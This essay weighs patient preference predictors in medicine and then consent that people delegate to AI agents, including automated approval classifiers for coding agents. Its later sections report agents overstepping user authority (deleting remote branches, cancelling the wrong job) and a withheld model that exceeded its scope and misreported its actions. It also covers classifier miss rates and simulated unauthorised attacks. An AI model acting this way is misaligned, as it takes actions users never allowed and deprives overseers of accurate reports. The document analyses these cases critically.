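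The rule has the same weakness as the assistant that always predicted yes for Ana. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If the other 25% would want treatment, the rule is wrong about all of them. Relatives who were right 75% of the time, whatever the patient wanted, would be just as accurate overall, but they would recognise about 75% of the people who wanted treatment.

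In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined tool, the *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about the treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, then look for correlations between their answers and characteristics such as age, sex and religion. If a patient couldn't make her own decision, a doctor would enter her condition and characteristics, and the tool would estimate what she would want.

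In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin (2018) gives a simplified example in which the patient is a 34-year-old unmarried man with a college degree. Among such men, 90% prefer the first of two treatments, 8% prefer the second and 2% don't mind, so the tool predicts with 90% confidence that he prefers the first.

Doctors could offer this prediction to the surrogate or provide it routinely. They could also follow it unless the family objects, or even over the family's objection.

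### Training a model on one patient

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann, Allen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version called P4 that would learn about the individual. Engineers would start with a large language model, which has already learned from a huge amount of text by other people. They would then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of text, here written by or about the patient. This might include emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. The hope is to create a "digital psychological twin" whose answers would match the patient's.

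P4 could also give reasons for its predictions. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier work. The model predicts that John wouldn't want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate with his family, and cites a 1990 email to his friend Jack, whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke. John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. His family could then decide how much weight to give the email.

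In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that the tool isn't needed in such cases, because people can read the email themselves and see more of its context than the model would preserve. Without such evidence, she thinks the model will at best rely on correlations in the wider population, while its answers sound as if they were based on knowledge of the patient. This is a good objection to simulating John when one email contains nearly all the relevant evidence. Software could still help find that email among thirty years of messages without imitating him. P4 would have a clearer advantage if it could combine hundreds of weak clues that would each mean little to a reader, but only tests can show whether it can.

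P4 may draw on social media posts, and its critics point out that people often post to make a particular impression. Earp and colleagues accept this, but reply that people may also present a flattering version of themselves when they discuss future care with a doctor. They suggest using interviews and health records alongside social media posts or in place of them, and want people to say in advance which data a model may use.

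### The tests so far

Earp and colleagues say their prototype of P4 is unfinished. The closest thing to a test of it is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a study by researchers including Starke and Jox, two of P4's critics. The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health, ageing and retirement to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped.

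The researchers trained three models: one on demographic data, one on information that health records are likely to contain, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. They trained each model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test. Average accuracy was up to 70.6%. All three models predicted people's answers better than their partners did.

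The comparison with partners is the most useful result, because the models and the partners faced the same question. The best model's accuracy of 70.6%, which means it was wrong about roughly 29 people in 100, is harder to interpret on its own. If 65% of the participants wanted CPR, for example, a rule that always predicted yes would be right 65% of the time.

Researchers have also tested GPT-4, a now outdated language model, on simulated patients. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes 50 synthetic cancer patients who each made 48 choices between two treatments. The treatments differed in expected survival, long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 received some of each patient's choices and had to predict others. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* used a similar method for decisions about accepting a kidney transplant, and reports that earlier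 work reached about 70% accuracy when preferences were fairly uniform. Both studies derived their synthetic data from surveys of real patients, but choices generated by a statistical model are probably more consistent than those of a frightened person.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study outside medicine in which a language model used interviews to predict people's preferences, attitudes and values. It scored about 85%, adjusted for how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The result is encouraging, but predicting whether someone would want a ventilator is a different task.

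These tests used hypothetical choices, made by simulated patients or by people well enough to answer a survey, so they don't show how well a predictor would do with patients who have lost the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues explain that this is hard to test because there may be no record of what such a patient wanted, and nobody can ask her now. She may die untreated, or recover with views that her illness has changed. The researchers suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing the predictions with what those people say shortly before they lose it and, where possible, after they recover.

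*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. A model could therefore predict a patient's survey answers perfectly and still be wrong about what she would want a few years later.

### Statistics about people like her

Sharadin asks whether it would still be wrong to decide for a patient using statistics about similar people if the predictions became much more accurate. Legal scholars have a related problem with *naked statistical evidence*, or statistics without any evidence specific to the case. In a standard example, a blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city, and another runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the smaller company. In a civil case, Jane only has to show that her claim is more likely than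 not, and the 99% figure seems to be enough. Yet most American courts would not find against the larger company on this evidence.

In Sharadin's medical example, you write an advance directive refusing extensive palliative care in certain circumstances, and then an accident puts you in exactly those circumstances. The hospital gives you the care anyway, because 99.94% of people with your characteristics want it. Its ethics board concludes that you really want it too, whatever you wrote. Nobody proposes using predictors this way. But Sharadin finds it hard to say what your complaint would be if the hospital is probably giving you what you want. He thinks it would be odd to want doctors to follow your directive just because you wrote it.

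The complaint is less odd if refusing treatment is a way of using a normative power. A patient who writes a directive has made a decision, and the hospital has overridden it. The hospital is acting like the neighbour who still thought it 78% likely that Ana wanted to lend her car after she had said no. This explanation doesn't depend on any special problem with statistics, and it gives no reason to object to a predictor when the patient has left no instructions.

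Another explanation is that using the statistics insults people's autonomy by treating their preferences as if group membership caused them. Sharadin is inclined to reject this. A guest might bring wine because his host listens to National Public Radio and he has read that its listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. He needn't believe that listening to the radio made her like wine. She might think he does and take offence, but he can explain that he only wanted to bring something she would enjoy. Sharadin concludes that if naked statistics are a serious problem in court, we should worry about them in hospitals too.

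E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler, who helped propose the predictor, think medicine differs from court. A predictor can use all the available evidence about the individual, and the family can correct it unless doctors have to follow it even when the family objects. In court, the evidence also has to overcome a presumption that the defendant isn't liable, but in medicine there is often no such presumption. If a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease needs a ventilator to survive pneumonia, neither using one nor withholding it is the default, so it makes sense to use whatever evidence there is. They think a predictor would be most valuable for patients who left no record of their wishes and have no friends or relatives to speak for them.

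This is a good reply for the ventilator, but it doesn't extend to CPR. Jardas and his colleagues accept that CPR is the default unless there is clear reason to think the patient opposed it. The Swiss study was also about CPR. A model that is wrong for 29 people in 100 doesn't usually provide a clear reason to let someone die, though it may be much more reliable for some patients than for others.

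### Facts the patient would not use

The philosopher Stephen John agrees with Sharadin about causes but worries about which facts a predictor uses. He imagines Jane, who has thought carefully about the religion she grew up with and decided it is true. If a predictor uses her religion to work out what she would want in a complicated case she has never considered, John thinks it respects her autonomy, because she might happily use the predictor herself to find out what she thinks. He thinks the same prediction would not respect her autonomy if it were based on her age, which plays no part in how she sees herself.

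Similarly, John might prefer that his son choose his birthday present by trying to think as John would, even if Alexa would be more likely to pick the right one. On this view, that preference doesn't rule out predictors, since giving patients the treatment they want also respects their autonomy.

Jardas and his colleagues reply that the predictor treats Jane's age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for treating her one way or another. They illustrate this with Tilquin, who is unconscious after a car accident and didn't want anyone to consider her place of birth when making decisions for her. The prediction has a 75% chance of matching the treatment she would want if her surrogate, Suarez, enters her birthplace, and a 55% chance if he leaves it out. They think Suarez faces a real dilemma, but only one side concerns Tilquin's autonomy. In their view, respecting her autonomy means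 helping her life go as she would want, which depends on the treatment she receives and not on how Suarez chose it.

Using the birthplace would give about 20 more of every 100 patients like Tilquin the treatment they want, which is a lot to give up. But the reply seems to define autonomy too narrowly. If Tilquin told Suarez not to use her birthplace, she made a decision about how others should decide for her. Ignoring that decision might bring her treatment closer to her values, but it would deny her the final say over something that is arguably hers to settle. In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz finds Jardas and his colleagues convincing on the objections they discuss, but thinks that people's preferences about their own preferences provide another autonomy-based objection that is at least as powerful.

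Jardas and his colleagues also imagine a game show in which you win a million dollars if your spouse correctly guesses which treatments you would want. You would presumably want your spouse to use the most accurate method, even if it relied on facts you consider irrelevant. But the prize depends only on accuracy, so the example doesn't show that accuracy is all people care about in a hospital.

According to the 2024 proposal, P4 would have an advantage here because it would rely on information about the individual rather than broad demographic categories. This would partly answer John's objection. But P4 would start from a model trained on other people's writing, so Jane's family might not be able to tell whether its prediction was based on her faith or on a guess about women her age.

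### The patient's voice

Starke and Jox warn that a fine-tuned model could use a patient's favourite phrases while giving the opinion most common in its original training data. Suppose 75 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment, and the model predicts a refusal for all of them, each in the patient's own style. It would be right 75 times, but the other 25 families would read a refusal that sounded like the patient, even though the patient would have wanted the treatment. Predictions based on a bare statistic would be wrong just as often, but families would find them easier to doubt.

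They also point out that language models sometimes give contradictory answers when a question is reworded. Nobody would rely on Ana's sister as a surrogate if she favored or opposed life support depending on how the doctor phrased the question.

Earp and colleagues accept that current models have this weakness, but say that people are also sensitive to how a question is framed. They see the influence of the original training data as a technical problem, because engineers can choose how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. A good test would use people whose views are unusual for their age and background. A model that has only learned how someone writes should predict these people's choices poorly, even if its average accuracy is high.

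Starke and Jox raise another objection that better engineering wouldn't resolve. They argue that respecting someone's autonomy means understanding and applying the reasoning behind her preferences, and that only another autonomous person can fully do this. Earp and colleagues doubt that understanding is necessary. Suppose Grandpa doesn't want treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his full mental and emotional capacities. His family can respect this wish without knowing his reasons.

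That seems right as long as his wish covers the situation. If he has a 40% chance of recovery but will need constant care, his family will have to work out what he would say, and it helps to know whether he was afraid of losing his mind or of being a burden. A model might still predict his answer correctly, but if it can't reliably explain the prediction, his family will find it hard to check.

### What patients and relatives want

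Jardas and his colleagues cite what was then the largest survey of patients' views on predictors. Nearly 80% wanted their surrogates or doctors to use one if it made surrogates more accurate. Of all respondents, 54% wanted their family to receive the prediction, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7% wanted doctors to follow it even then. Another 15% didn't want anyone to use it. Researchers have yet to show with incapacitated patients that a predictor makes surrogates more accurate.

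*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that most patients still want their loved ones to decide for them, and that this preference is particularly strong among African Americans. The study's subtitle gives the surrogates' view of predictors as "Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They Are Used". Patients may trust their families partly because they overestimate how much their families know about their wishes. Jardas and his colleagues report that only 21.8% of patients put family involvement first when their family doesn't know which treatment they want.

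Doctors disagree as well. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* found a wide range of attitudes among German anaesthesiologists and internists. A 2025 literature review, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, found 16 relevant articles, with more arguments against the tools than for them. Half of the articles were commentaries, which tend to attract objections, so the count is weak evidence of which side is right.

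### Two guesses and a decision

The German survey suggests that the doctors may disagree because they understand autonomy differently. Some may understand it as sovereignty, which prediction doesn't give the patient. Others may understand it as authenticity, which resembles Enoch's non-alienation and which better predictions could support. A surrogate's decision doesn't give the patient sovereignty either, so a patient who can't decide loses no say of her own when software guesses her choice instead of her sister doing so, unless she had asked for her sister to do it. Annoni (2025), in *It is not about autonomy*, doubts that the debate should be about autonomy.

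*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the output of these tools as a reconstruction of a patient's likely preferences, which is different from an expression of her will. But a relative's guess is also a reconstruction. If a predictor proved clearly more accurate than relatives for real patients, there would be a strong case for at least showing the family its prediction.

Unlike a predictor, though, Ana's sister has the legal authority to decide for her. A hospital would need a law allowing it to follow a predictor over her objection, and Shalowitz and colleagues note that US states might have to change their rules. Starke and Jox think relatives could end up following the predictor even without such a law, because they would find it hard to go against a prediction that experts considered more accurate than their own.

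The case for a predictor is much weaker if the patient will soon be able to answer. Suppose Ana is under sedation after her accident and will wake up tomorrow morning. If surgeons could repair her knee equally well tonight or next week, they should wait and ask her, even if a predictor gives a 95% chance that she would choose tonight. Her probable wishes could replace her answer only if the operation couldn't wait, as under German emergency law.

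Ana could also have used a predictor before the accident. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that P4 could draft an advance directive for a person to edit and approve while she still has capacity. If Ana had read and signed the draft, her doctors would be following her own decision, even if she had changed none of the software's suggestions.

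## To 2026: AI agents and consent given in advance

If Ana can adopt a directive that software drafted, she can presumably also tell software in advance how to answer requests on her behalf. Suppose in January she gave her assistant this instruction: "If my neighbour asks for the car when you can't reach me, and you're at least 95% sure I'd agree, tell him yes." This afternoon the neighbour asks, and the assistant estimates a 96% chance that she'd agree and tells him to take the car. He now seems to have permission, although Ana doesn't know he asked.

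### The coin toss

An assistant that tells the neighbour yes could be acting as a messenger, a delegate or a forecaster. A messenger reports a decision Ana has made about this loan. A delegate answers a request she hasn't considered, using authority she has given it. A forecaster only estimates what she would say. All three might send the same text, so the neighbour can't tell from the message whether Ana has done anything to release him.

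Under the January instruction, the neighbour has permission because Ana said he could act on the forecast, even though he would have had to wait if the figure had been 94%. Suppose she had instead told him to toss a coin whenever he needed the car, and to take it if the coin came up heads. If it did, he would have permission because she had said so, although a coin toss can't predict what she would say. Accuracy therefore isn't what releases him from his duty not to take the car, and without her instruction even a perfect forecast would leave that duty in place. Accuracy is, however, a good reason for her to choose the forecast over the coin.

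We could describe what Ana did in January as conditional consent. She has already agreed to every loan that meets her condition, as if she had said "take the car if it's raining", and the assistant detects whether the condition is met, as a rain gauge detects rain. Or we could say that she appointed the assistant as her proxy, so that its yes gives the neighbour permission, as her sister's would if she were the proxy. But a proxy acts in order to change what people owe each other, and it is doubtful that software does. Conditional consent avoids this problem because Ana does all the deciding, just as a vending machine can complete a sale while its owner is asleep without anyone having to claim that the machine agreed to sell.

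The exact condition matters when the assistant is wrong. If Ana had said "lend it whenever I'd agree", the neighbour would have permission only on days when she really would. Suppose her mother needs a lift to the hospital and the assistant, not knowing this, says yes. He would then have an excuse but not permission. Her actual instruction makes permission depend on the assistant's confidence, so on the same day he would have permission, and she couldn't complain that he had wronged her. She accepted the risk of such mistakes in January, much as Bolinger's patient does when he consents to surgery. Going by the assistant's past record, she would have refused about one in 46 of the loans it makes. She may think that is worth it to avoid answering messages in meetings.

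Ana's instruction also deals with the main objections to relying on a forecast alone. The neighbour's conduct is now sensitive, in Renzo's sense, to a decision Ana made, although she decided how to answer requests and not whether to make this loan. Someone who wants to be asked in person, like Pallikkathayil's colleague with the book, can choose not to give such an instruction.

The neighbour still has to meet her condition. If he takes the keys without asking the assistant because he guesses it would say yes, he is relying on a prediction of an answer that nobody has given.

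### Automated privacy consent

Personal data is an obvious place to try this kind of delegation, because people get far more requests for permission from websites and apps than from neighbours. Andreotta and Lundgren (2024), in *Automated Informed Consent*, discuss software that would learn people's privacy preferences and answer for them. They describe a version that rejects every request, a semi-automated version, and a fully automated one that can use machine learning.

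Rejecting all cookies is the easiest version to defend because it involves no consent. If the software refuses cookies Ana would have accepted, she may lose a convenience, but every website keeps its existing duties. If it accepts cookies she would have refused, its acceptance would, if valid, release a company from a duty she wanted it to keep.

Andreotta and Lundgren ask whether people who rely on such software could still give informed consent, and who would be responsible for its choices. They also worry about the personal data it would need. An assistant that reads all of Ana's messages to find out how much privacy she wants collects more personal data than most websites ask for.

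The 2018 article on automating consent by Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg supplied this subject's standard examples. According to the IEEE Computer Society, it considers software that could give notice for the company that wants the data, or choose and communicate consent for the user. Jones and her colleagues think either might improve on take-it-or-leave-it notices, but they would prefer a partnership in which systems respond to users and consent continues over time. One reason is that AI systems find unforeseen connections in data and put it to new uses, so neither Ana nor her assistant can know in January everything that a company might do with her data in June. Another is that connected devices collect data about people who have no direct relationship with the company. If a visitor talks near Ana's smart speaker, her assistant has no authority to consent for him.

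The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says that people should consent through "a clear affirmative act", so a good guess about what they would accept is not enough. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) quotes this phrase from one of the regulation's recitals. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the standard in 2019 to Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery. The lottery's entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing cookies. The judges held that people who left the tick in place had not validly consented, since they might not have noticed the box or read the text beside it.

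A forecast is worse evidence of agreement than that box, because the lottery players had at least been shown a request. Ana's January instruction is better evidence, because giving it was a clear act. But the GDPR also requires consent to be specific and informed. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) quotes a recital under which people should know at least who controls their data and for what purposes. If Ana told her assistant to accept whatever she would probably accept, she would know neither, so she probably wouldn't have consented to any particular company's use of her data. An instruction like "Share my location with this taxi firm when I book a ride" is more likely to count as consent. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, so some companies may not need it.

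Seymour and colleagues studied voice assistants. On Amazon's Alexa, an outside developer's app can ask for details such as the user's name and location. Alexa reads out the request, and the user has about eight seconds to answer "I approve" or "no". Alexa only relays the request and the answer, so the user still makes the decision, though perhaps without much thought. Seymour and colleagues also cite research on letting people delegate consent decisions to third parties, in which around 50% of users still wanted to decide for themselves. This finding supports offering delegation as an option rather than assuming that people want it.

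People who want an agent to consent for them need one that serves their interests. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* warns that companies that depend on data could jointly develop and promote lenient consumer agents, and that app stores could rank stricter ones lower. Suppose Ana picks a lenient agent because its maker told her it would copy her choices. Her instruction to the agent is a real act, but the maker has misled her about what she is authorising. Her consent might then be invalid for the same reason as consent to lend something to a neighbour who lied about where he was going.

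### Working out what she authorised

Most instructions are vaguer than the one Ana gave in January. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. But people don't authorise everything they expect. Ana may fully expect her nephew to take her bicycle without asking, even though she hasn't allowed it.

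Developers of coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, have had to turn this distinction into rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a separate AI model, the classifier, checks what the company's coding agent is about to do. The agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without a check. For most riskier actions, the classifier must decide whether the user authorised the action, even if it would serve the user's goal. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

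Anthropic's examples come from its own log of incidents. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Ana's assistant would make the same kind of mistake if she told it to lend out "the ladder" and it offered the neighbour one that her sister had left in the shed.

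The classifier sometimes misapplies the rule. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it let through 17% of them, or about 9. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred consent from something the user had said earlier, such as a vague request to tidy up or approval of a similar step.

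An assistant needs Ana's authority to act on her instruction, but not to work out what she meant by it. This distinction avoids an apparent regress, in which the assistant needs authority to act on its prediction of what she authorised, and then has to predict how far that authority goes. What she meant in January is a fact about the past, which the assistant can get right or wrong. The neighbour has her permission if the assistant gets it right, but not if it gets it wrong, unless she also told the assistant to settle any doubts about her instructions itself.

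This works only if there is a fact about what Ana meant. Suppose she buys a van in March and the neighbour asks to borrow it. She wasn't thinking about vans when she said "the car" in January, so she may not have meant either to include or to exclude one. The assistant can predict that she would have included the van if she had thought of it. But she never gave that instruction, and a hypothetical instruction has the same weakness as a hypothetical yes.

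Small extensions also add up. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each going slightly further than the one before, and each has a 95% chance of being within the user's instructions if the earlier ones were. The chance that all ten are is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

An agent that checks only whether each step reasonably extends the last could be fairly confident every time and still have a 40% chance of eventually doing something the user never authorised. It should compare each step with what the user said rather than with the previous step.

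Agents also pass work to other agents, and the receiving agent may be unable to tell another agent's instruction from the user's. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check tasks when one agent hands them over, while it can still determine whether the user asked for them. Similarly, if Ana authorises her assistant to lend the car to her neighbour, the assistant can't authorise the neighbour's assistant to lend it to his cousin.

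### Approval in the user's place

An agent could avoid most of these difficulties by asking every time. Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks when it needs to leave its *sandbox*, a restricted area in which it can work freely. But people who answer dozens of requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work.

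Both companies now give users the option of having a model approve actions for them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. The main agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. A separate reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After those denials, the main agent found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

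OpenAI's documentation for this feature, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is right in that the reviewer doesn't enlarge the area in which the agent can work freely. But the reviewer can approve actions that would otherwise have needed the user's yes, and those actions still need a source of permission. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones for which the user has given enough authorisation. For a high-risk action, the reviewer therefore has to find permission in what the user has already said. If the user has said nothing specific about a low-risk action, the permission has to come from their decision to turn the feature on.

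The companies have published several results:

| Source | What the model reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went too far | Let 17% through |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Real requests to act outside the sandbox | Approved 99.1% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic cases of going too far | Denied 90.3% |
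| Anthropic | 1,053 dangerous commands | Blocked 89%; human testers blocked 13.6% |

The 99.1% is little evidence of safety, because OpenAI compared the reviewer with requests that users had approved, and a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The results for actions that went too far are more useful. But Anthropic's examples are real but few and OpenAI's are synthetic, so the results don't show which company's reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues say that people should not treat theirs as a guarantee of security.

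The most striking result is that Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed, so 110 got past both. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The gap between the testers and the classifier is too large to dismiss, although the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

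A defender of asking could reply that the testers' clicks were at least their own decisions. On a communicative view such as Bolinger's, a person who clicks "approve" out of habit has probably given permission. But someone who approves a dangerous command without reading it has hardly decided anything about that command, and a careful delegate might be better at keeping the agent to what she wants. She would also have made one real decision when she turned the feature on. The different rejection rates suggest asking her about the plan, where her attention is more useful, and letting the classifier handle the individual commands.

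A reviewer should sometimes stop an action that is probably fine. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions go too far, and the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's first two tests. It would block about 8 of those 10 and about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five of every six blocks would be unnecessary. That seems acceptable, because after an unnecessary block the agent usually just has to try again, while a missed deletion could destroy a week's work. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to go back to the user.

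In August 2026 Anthropic made this setting the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps on those plans. Users who have never chosen a setting get a notice, and their new sessions then start with automated approval. The Planet49 ruling was about personal data and doesn't settle whether this is acceptable, but it raises a similar worry. A user who reads the notice and carries on has arguably authorised the classifier, but a user who closes it unread may not have, even if the classifier protects her files better than she would.

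### Withdrawing the instruction

Ana must be able to change her mind about the January instruction. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it. According to Seymour and colleagues, Alexa's spoken consent seemed to fall short of this standard because users had to follow a different procedure to withdraw. Since Ana gave her instruction in one sentence, she should be able to withdraw it the same way.

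Her assistant might use a prediction to override her withdrawal of consent. Suppose she messages it at noon, "Don't lend anyone the car today", and it predicts with 97% confidence that she is only cross and will feel differently by one o'clock. She authorised it to predict her answer when it couldn't reach her, not to predict whether she meant an answer she had already given.

Withdrawal may come too late for someone who has already relied on the assistant. If the neighbour set off at half past eleven, he had permission when he left, and he should bring the car back once he hears. If Ana tells the assistant to stop but a fault delays the message, and it lends the car at one, his position is harder. Similarly, in the law of agency, when a company dismisses a salesman without telling his customers, they can generally hold the company to orders he goes on taking. The same rule seems fair for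 the neighbour, since Ana set up the system that told him yes.

Data is harder to get back than a car. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that once developers have trained a model on someone's data, it is very difficult to remove its influence without retraining the model. In their example, a voice actor agrees to the use of his recordings for audiobooks, but a model trained on them could also make his voice endorse a politician. An assistant should therefore need a clearer instruction to share Ana's voice than to lend her car, even if it is equally confident that she would agree to both.

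An instruction can also expire. In Codex, a user can approve an action once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Neither approval outlasts the session, which limits the damage if the user forgets what she approved. Ana's instruction has no end date, and by next January she may have a new car and a new neighbour, and may have forgotten the instruction.

### What she can't hand over

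Ana can authorise her assistant to waive only her own claims. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, imagines an agent that posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. The agent should get the friends' consent as well as Alice's, because the friends also have an interest in who sees the picture. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who seems to make a similar distinction. He uses automated approval for all his own coding, but he personally checks each of the agent's reviews of other teams' work.

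Ana may also be the only one who can waive some of her own claims. Suppose she told her assistant to agree to sex with her partner whenever it was 99% sure that she would. Hardly anyone would think that the assistant's agreement gave him permission. The risk of error can't fully explain this, because the answer seems the same at 99.99%. Enoch's view that people's deepest commitments about sex include having the final say explains part of it. Ana did have some say when she gave the instruction, but she has none at the time, about this person and this evening, and most people want to keep that say.

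Medical decisions fall in between. People can appoint someone to decide for them if they lose capacity, and perhaps they could appoint software if the law allowed it. It is harder to see why a surgeon should accept an AI assistant's consent on behalf of a patient who is awake and able to talk, since the surgeon needs to know that the patient herself understands the operation.

Anthropic has built a practical limit of this kind into Claude Code. Its automated-approval classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must turn off automated approval or run the command herself, so she keeps her power over her secrets but can't delegate it to the classifier.

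The broadest grant would be "do anything you think I'd accept". It isn't obviously invalid, since some married couples give each other nearly that much permission. But a person who gives it to software can't foresee most of what she is allowing. Solove, in *Murky Consent* (2024), similarly argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction, because people rarely understand what they are agreeing to and companies ask too often. He proposes that the law treat such consent as a weak licence. Companies could still rely on it, but they would owe duties of loyalty and have to avoid unreasonable risks and uses that people don't expect.

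The same idea seems right for a broad grant of permission to an assistant. The grant could cover lending a ladder or moving a meeting, which do little harm and are easy to put right, but not selling Ana's house, however sure the assistant is that she would sell. A user who wants to authorise something serious can say so specifically.

Many people grant broad permissions when they can. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that many users have written standing rules that allow almost any command. When a user turns on automated approval, the software sets aside the broadest of these rules. This doesn't wrong the user, just as the neighbour doesn't wrong Ana by leaving her car in the drive.

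### A model that carried on without asking

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that one reason was that the model tended, in internal tests, to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back. It also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

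According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. One reason may be that practical problems and limits on its authority can both keep an agent from finishing a task. If Ana has agreed to lend the car and it won't start, her assistant should help the neighbour charge the battery. If she has refused, it should stop trying to get him the car.

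Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported a much better result for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised attacks in simulations. A perfect score on one test of scope is therefore weak evidence of whether a model will stay within a different limit.

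Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It also quotes the company's earlier explanation for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which cited scope, authorisation and the way the model "communicates back to the user". Inaccurate reports from an agent are particularly damaging when someone has consented in advance. If Ana's assistant lends the car to a stranger and tells her that it was in the drive all afternoon, she has no reason to withdraw the instruction.
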